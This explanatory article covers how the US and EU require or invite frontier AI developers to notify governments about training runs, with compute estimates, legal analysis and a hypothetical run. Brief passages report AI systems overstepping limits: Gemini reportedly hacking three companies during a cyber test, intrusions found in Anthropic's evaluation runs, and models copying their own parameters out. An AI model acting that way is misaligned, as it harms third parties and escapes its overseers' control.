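# Formal and Informal Notification of Governments About Frontier AI Training Runs

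## What it means to tell a government about a training run

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produce these models in training runs. During a run, tens of thousands of specialised chips process enormous amounts of text and other data to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. A run lasts weeks or months, and the planning starts months earlier. A government may know nothing about any of this until the company releases the model or something goes wrong.

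Notification means telling a public authority about a training run. It is formal when a rule requires the notice and sets a trigger, a deadline, a recipient and a penalty. It is informal when a developer shares information by choice or under an agreement, with no legal penalty for withholding it. Governments in the United States and Europe have used both kinds since 2023, and people disagree about whether formal notification adds enough to be worthwhile. Much of the disagreement is about timing, because what a developer can usefully tell a government changes a good deal between the first plan and the public release.

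### The stages of a model's life

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides a model's life into development (design, training and enhancement) and deployment. A finer division is more useful for notifying governments: planning, pre-training, reinforcement learning, internal deployment and release.

During planning, engineers choose the model's architecture, size and data, and the company reserves chips and electricity. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that companies plan these runs carefully because of the money at stake. A developer can therefore tell a government, well before training starts, roughly how large the run will be, when it will begin, where the chips are and how it plans to protect the resulting model. It cannot say what the model will be able to do, because the model does not exist yet.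 A developer can schedule a run to the month. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. The public knows about the delay because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, chose to announce it.

Pre-training is the long main run, in which the model acquires its general knowledge and abilities. A government in contact with the developer at this point could learn whether the run is on schedule, how early versions perform, and whether anyone has tried to steal them. But early performance can be misleading. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early models in GPT-3's development scored close to zero on an arithmetic benchmark, and that scores rose well above chance only at a certain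 scale of training. Some researchers think such jumps come from how the tests are scored. Either way, the developer may not know during the run what the finished model will be able to do.

In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the pre-trained model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. At this stage, a government could find out what the company is teaching the model to do, such as writing software or probing computer networks, and see the first serious results on dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. An official told only about the pre-training plan would therefore have a poor picture of the finished model.

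Developers usually deploy a model internally, for their own use, before any customer sees it. That use may include research on the next model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, and that competition may lead them to withhold more of these systems from outside customers. Outsiders get no signal when a model is deployed internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that American drug companies submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins, whereas AI developers' duties apply mainly at external release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the information a government could request into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. In October 2026 the group Americans for Responsible Innovation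 proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

Once a model is released, officials can use it and read its documentation like anyone else, so they have little advantage over the public unless they heard something earlier.

### Estimating a run before it starts

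The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips perform. For the language models in question a simple formula gives a good approximation:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter for each token (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to correct the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, in which case only those active parameters count.

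Take a hypothetical run with 1 trillion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10¹² × (5 × 10¹³), or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and gets 40% of that peak in practice. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and finish the run in 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days. At $1.80 an hour for each chip, a rental price that Heim and Koessler call rather optimistic, the computing alone costs about $375 million.

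The hypothetical run passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold, on day 3, and 10²⁶, the threshold in the American rule of 2023 to 2025, on day 29. If the duty to notify began only when the run crossed a threshold, the developer would give notice after training had started, and about a month after under the American rule. But the developer knew the number of parameters and tokens before day 1, so a duty that applies to the plan can require notice before training starts. The estimate does not have to be very precise. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers, accepts any estimate accurate to within 30%, partly because developers may have to make it before training ends. For this run, that margin gives a range of 2.1 to 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above both thresholds. A run estimated at 0.9 × 10²⁶ would be a harder case under the American rule, because its range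 would include the threshold.

One can also calculate a run's compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Heim and Koessler value this method because the owner of a data centre can use it without seeing the model or its data. Someone who knew only that 100,000 of these chips ran for 87 days could work out that the run used at most 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure at full speed. A developer who reported a tenth of the true number would have to explain what the chips were doing for the rest of the time.

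Which computing to include in the total is less settled. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Those figures date from 2024, before reinforcement learning used as large a share of computing as it does now. The Commission wants developers to count nearly all computing that contributes to the model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the computing used to generate all 100 counts, but failed experiments and safety evaluations do not. If computing beyond pre-training added 50% to the hypothetical run, one developer could honestly report 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and another 4.5 × 10²⁶ for the same model.

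### From no contact to clearance

The table lists six forms of contact between a developer and a government, from weakest to strongest, each applied to the same hypothetical training run.

| Form of contact | What happens before the run | If the developer says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Officials rely on the press, rumour or public records | Nothing |
| Informal sharing | An executive mentions the size and start date in a meeting | Nothing, and officials may never notice the gap |
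| Written agreement | The developer shares what a signed document lists | Officials can complain or end the agreement |
| Formal notice | The developer files its plan by a legal deadline and starts on its own schedule | The law provides a penalty |
| Notice with a waiting period | The developer files its plan, then holds off for, say, 30 days | The law penalises both silence and an early start |
| Clearance | The developer applies and starts only after the government agrees | The run is unlawful |

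Formal notice is the first form under which a developer breaks the law by staying silent. A waiting period gives the government some control over when training starts, and a clearance requirement lets the government decide when it can start. A government can also use several forms at once. European Union law requires developers to give notice, and the Commission's AI Office also encourages "close informal cooperation" with them during training.

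A waiting period can come after training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists speed limits among its principles for a federal law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, for an initial 60 to 90 days a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. In the hypothetical run, that period would start after training had finished, so the chips would still begin pre-training on day 1 as planned.

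A power to block, which is easy to confuse with clearance, lets a training run go ahead unless an official acts, instead of making it wait until one does. Diario TI reports that Amodei would let regulators stop training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a narrower draft bill, which Anthropic took to Congress in October 2026, that would have the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to suspend a dangerous model. A power to block also depends on notice in a way that clearance does not, since an agency can hardly stop a run it doesn't know about.

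### Testing, incident reports and transparency

Debates about notification often confuse four things that governments receive at different times and that contain different facts. Notice of a training run describes a plan, while pre-release testing examines an existing model, so in the hypothetical case testing could hardly begin in earnest until about three months after the run started. The American effort of mid-2026 concerned pre-release testing. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described a voluntary scheme for evaluating models before public release, with open questions about which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. A developer could cooperate fully with such a scheme without mentioning a run until it was over.

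Developers file incident reports after something has gone wrong. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers must report incidents including serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying its own parameters out. Developers can take months to disclose an incident when no duty requires them to report it promptly. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a May 2026 incident in which Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test of its cyber abilities. Google disclosed it in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

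A company will usually disclose less to the public than it would to one agency in confidence. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, none of which gives advance notice of a particular run. Anthropic's delay shows that public statements are useful but limited. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a personal blog, points out that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its October share prospectus. It also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, so Anthropic is the only source for both. A formal notice would at least have put the original date on file before the company changed it.

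One legal instrument can combine several kinds of notification. The 2023 US executive order on AI called for training plans, security measures and safety test results together, which may be one reason people confuse them.

### Whether a government needs to know beforehand

One reason to notify a government before training is to give it time to prepare. An agency that hears of the hypothetical run at the planning stage has at least 87 days to find testers, arrange secure facilities and decide what to look for, while an agency that hears at release has none. Harm can also occur before release. Several of the 2026 incidents on KTVU's list happened during the companies' own tests, including the three intrusions that Anthropic found when it reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs. Notice of a run would not have prevented those, but officials would have known roughly when to start asking about a new model.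 Early notice can also help protect the model from theft. The parameters are a file, and a thief can copy it without spending the $375 million. The file has to be protected during training, which is why Heim and Koessler want developers to estimate compute early and secure the run accordingly. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters for this reason. A government may know of threats that the company does not, but it can pass on a warning only if it knows there is a model to protect.

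One objection to requiring notice before training is that developers have the least to report then. Heim and Koessler, who favour notification, call compute a very crude proxy for risk. Amodei argues that the danger depends on how carefully a developer trains a model and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong, and a government can learn neither from a start date and a FLOP count. A government may also be able to find out about a training run in other ways. Sastry and colleagues stress that large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power, although a government cannot tell from a busy data centre which model is being trained or why. They also warn that reporting schemes can leak commercial and strategic secrets, and a file of every developer's plans would be an attractive target. A notice achieves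 little if nobody at the agency can act on it. If the agency can test the finished model thoroughly before release, it will learn far more from the test than from the plan. This last argument is strong for models that will be released to the public, but much weaker for a model that the company first uses to develop its successor or never releases.

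## The American reporting rule of 2023 to 2025

Companies in the United States had a formal duty to report large training runs for just under a year. President Joe Biden ordered the reports in October 2023, the Commerce Department began to demand them in January 2024, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. During that time, the department drafted a permanent rule with fixed dates and definitions, but it never took effect.

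### What the order required

Section 4.2 of Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order did not bind companies directly. It defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and finding software flaws for cyberattacks.

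A developer can't apply that definition before training, so the order set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which would stand until the Secretary chose something else. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Companies above the threshold had to report:

- ongoing and planned training, with the physical and cyber security around it
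- who owned and held the model's weights (another word for its parameters), and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done about them.

Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, its location and its total computing power.

Only the first item is notice of a training run in the strict sense. Until the government had written its own guidance, companies were to report any red-team tests they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software to influence events. The wording covers tests that a company "has conducted", so a company that had run none may have had nothing to report under this item.

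### A power to survey industry

Congress had passed no law on AI training, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. He required the reports under section 705, which lets the president collect information. This is a more modest power than the act's best-known ones, which let a president put government orders ahead of private orders or pay companies to expand production.

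Section 705 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he needs it to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this includes studies of whether industry can support the national defence. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. Anyone who wilfully fails to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial next to the $375 million of computing in the hypothetical run described earlier, so the prison term is the more serious threat, though a prosecutor would have to prove that somebody kept silent on purpose.

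The Commerce Department has long used this power to survey particular industries. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memo by the legal research group LawAI, cites an assessment of supply chains for information and communications technology that ended in February 2022. The department had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the surveys for the department, wrote general regulations for them in 2015.

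The AI survey went out on January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that agencies had used the Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results". Owners of large clusters had to report too. The announcement stressed test results and did not mention advance notice of training.

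A survey is an awkward way to get advance notice. According to *§ 702.6 Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security starts with a letter to a person whom the government has already identified as a supplier or customer in the industry. That works well enough for a handful of famous AI companies, but it can't find a developer unknown to the government, whose notice would arguably be most useful. The Bureau also tells companies that it regards forecasts in its surveys as speculative and wants them only for aggregate statistics. A planned training run is also a forecast, but officials need to know about that particular run to prepare for it.

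### The rule proposed in September 2024

In response, the Bureau published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11 for a standing duty to report, with 30 days for comments. The duty applied to American citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. Universities and research centres were covered as well as businesses. All of them had to notify the Bureau if they were conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to within six months. They also had to notify it if they acquired, developed or came into possession of a large cluster. The Bureau left the lower biological threshold to a separate survey.

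The duty to report depended only on the number of operations used in training. A developer did not have to judge whether its model would be dangerous, so a reluctant company could not use that judgment as an excuse not to report. The Bureau defined training broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it did not explain whether a developer should add the stages together. A developer that used 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations for pre-training and 0.4 × 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold only if the two stages counted as one run.

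Reporting would have worked as follows:

1. By January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15 each year, the developer emails the Bureau a notice of any covered activities planned for the next six months.
2. The Bureau sends questions, and the developer answers all of them within 30 calendar days.
3. If the notice or the answers are incomplete, the developer has 14 days to resubmit them, and another 14 each time they are still incomplete.
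4. If the Bureau wants something clarified, the developer has seven days, with the option of asking for more.
5. For the next seven quarters the developer either reports new activities or confirms that it has none.

The first email would reveal little beyond the existence of a plan. The substance would come in the answers to the Bureau's follow-up questions. The Bureau had to ask about the same three subjects as Biden's order, plus anything else bearing on a model's safety and reliability or on national security, and it could add other questions. It set itself no deadline for sending the questions.

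If the hypothetical developer decides in March to begin its 87-day run on September 1, it must notify the Bureau by April 15. If the Bureau sends its questions on May 1, the answers are due by May 31, three months before training starts. A developer that decided on April 16 and started the same day would not have to notify the Bureau until July 15, four days after the run had ended. Few companies could organise a run of this size that quickly. But the Bureau did not define how firm an intention had to be to count as a plan, so a company could have delayed its notice somewhat.

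The proposal did not require a developer to wait for the Bureau's questions, or for its reaction to the answers, before starting, so it was formal notice without a waiting period.

The fifth step would have made a missing email stand out in the quarters after a company had notified the Bureau. But a company that had never notified the Bureau would have had no duty to confirm that it had nothing to report, so officials could not have distinguished a developer with no plans from one that was hiding them.

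The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time. It believed that "all or virtually all" models then in use had been trained with less compute than the 10²⁶ threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models. The Bureau expected the number of companies to grow, though it planned to update the thresholds, which could have slowed that growth.

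### Cluster owners and cloud providers

A developer's notice depends on the developer's honesty. Reports on computing clusters offered a partial check, because they came from whoever had the hardware.

Under the proposal, a cluster counted if its machines were linked by networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. The interim criteria in Biden's order had set a lower networking threshold, of over 100 gigabits per second, and had required the machines to be in a single data centre, a condition the Bureau dropped. The 100,000 chips in the hypothetical run have a combined peak of exactly 10²⁰ operations per second, so they would have met the order's computing threshold but needed one more chip to meet the Bureau's.

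At the working speed assumed for that run, a cluster of this size could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a 91-day quarter. If its owner reported the cluster and no developer had reported a run, the Bureau would have had good reason to ask who was using it. There could be an innocent explanation, since companies also use clusters to serve customers and to train many smaller models. A developer could also have avoided this check by using a cluster half as large, which its owner would not have had to report. That cluster would need about 58 days to pass 10²⁶ operations, a practical length for a training run.

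The check is also much weaker when the developer owns the cluster rather than renting it, because both reports then come from the same company.

Biden's order also told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would identify the customer and disclose the existence of the training run. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to give the same information to the American provider, which would forward it to the department. Until the department set its own criteria, a model met this description if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster that met the order's interim test. The order also called for identity checks on foreign resellers' customers, covering their names, addresses, means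 of payment and the IP addresses they used to log in.

The White House announced a draft of the cloud rule in January 2024. The rule had a different legal basis from the reporting requirement for developers, so a court could have struck down that requirement without affecting the cloud provisions. Biden's letter to Congress, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, tied the cloud rule to a continuing national emergency over malicious cyber activity, for which presidents draw on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

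The table shows who would have told the department about a run above 10²⁶ operations on a cluster above the threshold if both proposals had taken effect.

| Who trains, and where | Developer's notice | Cluster owner's report | Cloud provider's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company, own cluster | Yes | Yes, from the same company | No |
| American company, rented American cluster | Yes | Yes | No |
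| Foreign company, rented American cluster | Generally no | Yes | Yes, naming the customer |
| Foreign company, foreign cluster | No | No | No |

The arrangement in the second row left a gap if an American developer renting a cluster failed to give notice. The owner's report would show that the hardware existed but not necessarily who was using it, so the Bureau would have had to ask. The proposals required a cloud provider to name the company training the model only when the customer was foreign.

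### Objections and replies

Critics objected most to the rule's legal basis. Mehra (2025) sets out their case at length in *Executive Orders on AI*, written for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information in order to administer the Act, which exists to secure goods needed for national defence. Presidents have mostly used the Act for tangible things such as minerals, ventilators and vaccines. AI is not in short supply. On this reading, reports about the risks of AI models would help the government write future regulations, which is not what the Act is for. Mehra adds that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which they hesitate to read a broad law as granting a power of great economic or political significance.

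The Bureau had tried to meet this objection in its 2024 proposal by linking each kind of information to military supply. It said manufacturers already used AI in aircraft, signals intelligence and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know which companies could build advanced models. The government needed test results because an unreliable model could cause a fatal accident in a weapon, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the armed forces depended on. It also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities so that it could prepare for adversaries who used them. The first three links seem fairly direct, but the last is looser, since whether a model helps a terrorist make a weapon is more a question of public safety than of industrial supply.

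Mehra's account of the order's purpose is also not quite fair. The concerns in the brief about fraud, discrimination and the labelling of AI content come from the opening statements of Biden's order, which cover AI policy as a whole. Section 4.2 has a narrower stated purpose, the continuous availability of safe and reliable AI, including for national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. Mehra also accepts that courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. That covers much of what Biden asked for. The remaining dispute is over how closely each question has to serve defence.

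LawAI considered the public arguments against the order legally dubious, but was uneasy that Biden wanted reports indefinitely, whereas earlier surveys had each covered an industry at one time. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush warned that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. A Lawfare article argues that Title VII of the Act, which contains section 705, was meant to play only a marginal role. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* calls for Congress to approve any new interpretation of the Act.

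This objection is stronger than the claim that the Act has nothing to do with AI. A single survey of AI companies looks much like what the Bureau has always done, but Congress would normally create a permanent reporting system for a new industry. The Act itself was also temporary, and according to LawAI, Congress had last renewed it in 2019 for a term ending in September 2025. Nobody had sued over the order when LawAI wrote in July 2024, and Trump revoked it before there was a final rule to challenge.

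Companies also had reason to worry about trade secrets. Their answers would have described future models, security measures and known weaknesses, and the Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and invited advice on how to collect and store it. Section 705 forbids officials to publish what a company submits in confidence, unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same fine and prison term as a company that refuses to answer. The rule protects well against careless or disloyal officials but does little against a foreign intelligence service that breaks into the Bureau's computers. The proposal had no specific safeguards against such a breach, only the request for advice.

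The Bureau estimated that all respondents together would need 5,000 hours a year to comply with the rule, roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. That is about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 each for five. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the cost would be small for companies that can afford such runs. Mehra predicts significant spending on staff and systems, and delays in releasing products, but gives no dollar figure. The proposal seems unlikely to cause such delays, because a developer could start training or release a model without waiting for the Bureau. A later rule might have required much more, and the burden would have been heavier for a university or small company that crossed the threshold.

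The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, thought the Bureau was asking for too little, and the proposal did have gaps. It did not require a developer to run any particular safety test, or to tell the Bureau before using a finished model internally. Weeks or months could pass between a worrying discovery and the next quarterly notice. The proposal also gave officials no power to stop a run if the developer's answers were alarming.

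The Bureau could not easily have fixed all of this. Section 705 is a power to gather information, so a rule that ordered safety tests or delayed training would have needed a different legal basis. Such a rule would also have strengthened the argument that Biden was using a supply statute to regulate AI safety. Both those who wanted a tougher rule and those who thought the existing one unlawful were in effect arguing for going to Congress.

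### How it ended

President Trump rescinded Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This was 101 days after the Bureau's deadline for comments. The Bureau had planned to add its rule to the federal regulations as section 702.7, but in a July 2026 copy of the eCFR, that part still ends at section 702.6, so the rule is not in force. It is unclear whether the Bureau formally withdrew the proposal, but this makes little practical difference because a proposed rule is not binding.

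The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act. As long as Congress keeps section 705 in force, a president could order another survey of AI companies without a new law. Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI relies on voluntary cooperation instead.

The Bureau stated in its September proposal that it had collected information from companies through the 2024 survey, and it excused those that had answered in full from submitting the same information again. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* describes initial responses from major AI developers and computing providers. The Bureau's proposal does not name the respondents, give their number or indicate whether any of them reported a run above 10²⁶ operations before starting it. The Bureau thought few if any existing models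 had crossed that threshold, so the answers may have dealt mostly with plans, security and computing clusters.

The quarterly notices, which were meant to bring unknown developers forward and give officials months of warning before a training run, never began. The survey gave the Bureau some information, but only about companies it already knew.

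## The European Union's duty to notify

The European Union has a standing duty to notify, like the one that the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security drafted but never finished. Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission about their largest models, and since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to do so. The threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the notice is usually due sooner. But the notice contains essentially only a number of FLOP and an explanation of how the developer calculated it, which is much less than developers would have had to tell the Bureau.

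### What Articles 51 and 52 require

The duty covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risk here means a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because nobody can measure the capabilities of an untrained model, the law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, unless the developer shows otherwise. The Commission can adjust the threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, which is quicker than amending the law.

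The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the provision as it stood in July 2026, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the criterion "or it becomes known that it will be met". The quoted words make advance notice possible. If the developer fails to notify the Commission and it learns of the model another way, it can designate the model as a systemic-risk model and fine the developer. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months later but must give new reasons.

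A developer may argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and before training it can offer only forecasts, such as benchmark scores extrapolated from smaller models. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission strongly advises such a developer to include any other information relevant to the model's abilities, including its architecture, number of parameters and training techniques. A developer that contests the classification therefore reveals far more about its plans than one that accepts it. Promising good safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The developer's obligations continue unless and until the Commission accepts the argument. Even then, the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially.

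The hypothetical run would almost certainly not escape this way, because it uses 30 times the threshold and the Commission considers how far a model exceeds it.

### When the two weeks begin

Article 52 does not explain when a developer "knows" that a future model will cross the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory passages, explains that developers can know this beforehand because training takes considerable planning and companies allocate computing power in advance. Under the guidelines, a developer should estimate the total compute it will use before starting a large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify. If the estimate is lower, the developer should track its actual and expected use throughout the model's life, and notify if the total is going to cross the threshold.

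Suppose the developer of the hypothetical run settles on its size on March 1 and starts training on September 1.

| Date | Event | Effect under the European rules |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The developer estimates 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | The two weeks begin |
| March 15 | Last day to notify | The Commission learns the estimate and the method |
| September 1 | Pre-training starts | The model's "lifecycle" begins, in the Commission's view |
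| September 3 | The total passes 10²⁵ FLOP | The presumption of systemic risk applies |
| November 26 | Pre-training ends | No further notice is due |

The March 15 deadline is a month earlier than the American proposal's. The gap is wider for a developer that decides on April 16 to train and starts the same day. The Bureau would have had to wait until July 15, after the run ended, but the developer must notify the Commission by April 30, when the run is about a sixth complete.

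Even so, the European rule does not guarantee notice before training. Developers should estimate a run's compute before it starts, but they can notify the Commission up to two weeks after the estimate. A developer that put off its estimate until the eve of training could claim to have met the deadline by giving notice two weeks later. The Commission could reply that a company that had reserved 100,000 chips for three months must have known sooner that the rule would apply. It is unclear who would win, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

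The notice is short. Developers email it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* mentions practical guidance for doing so. The notice should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it. The Commission's list does not include the start date, the location of the chips or the plan for protecting the model, though the developer has a rough idea of all three by then. An official who received the hypothetical developer's email in March could tell that a very large model was coming, but would have to ask when to expect it.

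### Distilled and modified models

The Commission counts training compute broadly, including planned reinforcement learning, but makes an exception for distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate another, usually larger, "parent" model. The compute used to train the parent does not count towards the new model's total, although the compute used to generate private training data does. A company could train a parent model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, keep it in-house, and release a capable smaller model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller model would not trigger a notice, though the Commission could still designate it.

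The Commission also treats everything a developer does to a model after pre-training as work on the same model. If the hypothetical developer decided after March to add another 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning, Article 52 would not require a second notice. A company could release several increasingly capable versions from one pre-training run, and the Commission might have only the original figure.

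A company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the modified version if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original is a systemic-risk model, a company that becomes responsible in this way must send its own notice.

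For the hypothetical model, a third of the original training compute is 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that modified the model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would normally not have to notify, although that is nine times the threshold for a new model. If the company doesn't know how much compute went into the original and can't estimate it, the threshold for a modification falls to a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is some 30 times lower.

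The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, and it didn't want to discourage people from modifying small ones. It concedes that few modifications may currently meet the threshold. This seems to be a weakness, given the estimates Heim and Koessler cite of how much a model can improve after pre-training. Someone could add dangerous abilities to a model with far less than a third of its original compute. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat this as a significant change, but it would first have to find out about the modification.

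### What follows a notice

A developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce its risks. It must also protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks, and record and report serious incidents. These duties come from the model's classification, so a developer that fails to notify still has them. According to the guidelines, risk assessment and reduction continue throughout the model's lifecycle, which starts with the large pre-training run, not with release.

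Most large developers have chosen to show compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the EU published on July 10, 2025. Its safety and security chapter, meant for developers of systemic-risk models, calls for two main documents: a framework that describes how the company assesses and manages risks across its models, and a report on each model before release. The framework could give the AI Office some idea of how the hypothetical developer would handle a worrying result in October. The report would contain the results themselves, but it would probably arrive after training had ended.

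Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal obligations. The Commission expects it to explain how its own measures meet them, for instance by comparing those measures with the Code, and warns that it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission monitors signatories' commitments more closely but makes fewer other demands of them, and it may reduce a fine if a company has kept its commitments.

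The notification process does not delay the training run. The developer can start training the day after it emails the Commission, or may already have started, and does not need a reply. Silence from the Commission does not mean approval, because the process does not involve approval.

The Commission's strongest remedies also concern the market. It can restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal or recall, but the hypothetical model is not on the market in September. The Commission's closest thing to a power over training is its ability to demand measures that reduce risk. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested that such measures could include cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed a safety problem. It is still unclear how far the Commission could use this power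 on a model in training.

### Informal contact during training

Because the notice contains so little, the AI Office depends on developers to volunteer more information. It encourages informal contact during training to help developers comply with the rules and release their models on time. It also expects developers of systemic-risk models to report proactively, whether or not they have signed the Code. It has not specified what developers should mention in informal conversations or how often to hold them. A company that sent only the legally required email would not break any rule on notification.

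Avoiding informal contact might, however, attract more attention. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that in August 2026 the AI Office sent one set of formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal compliance talks. Companies that had been talking to the AI Office apparently did not receive that set. The European system is therefore mixed, in that informal contact is optional but officials can respond to its absence with formal powers.

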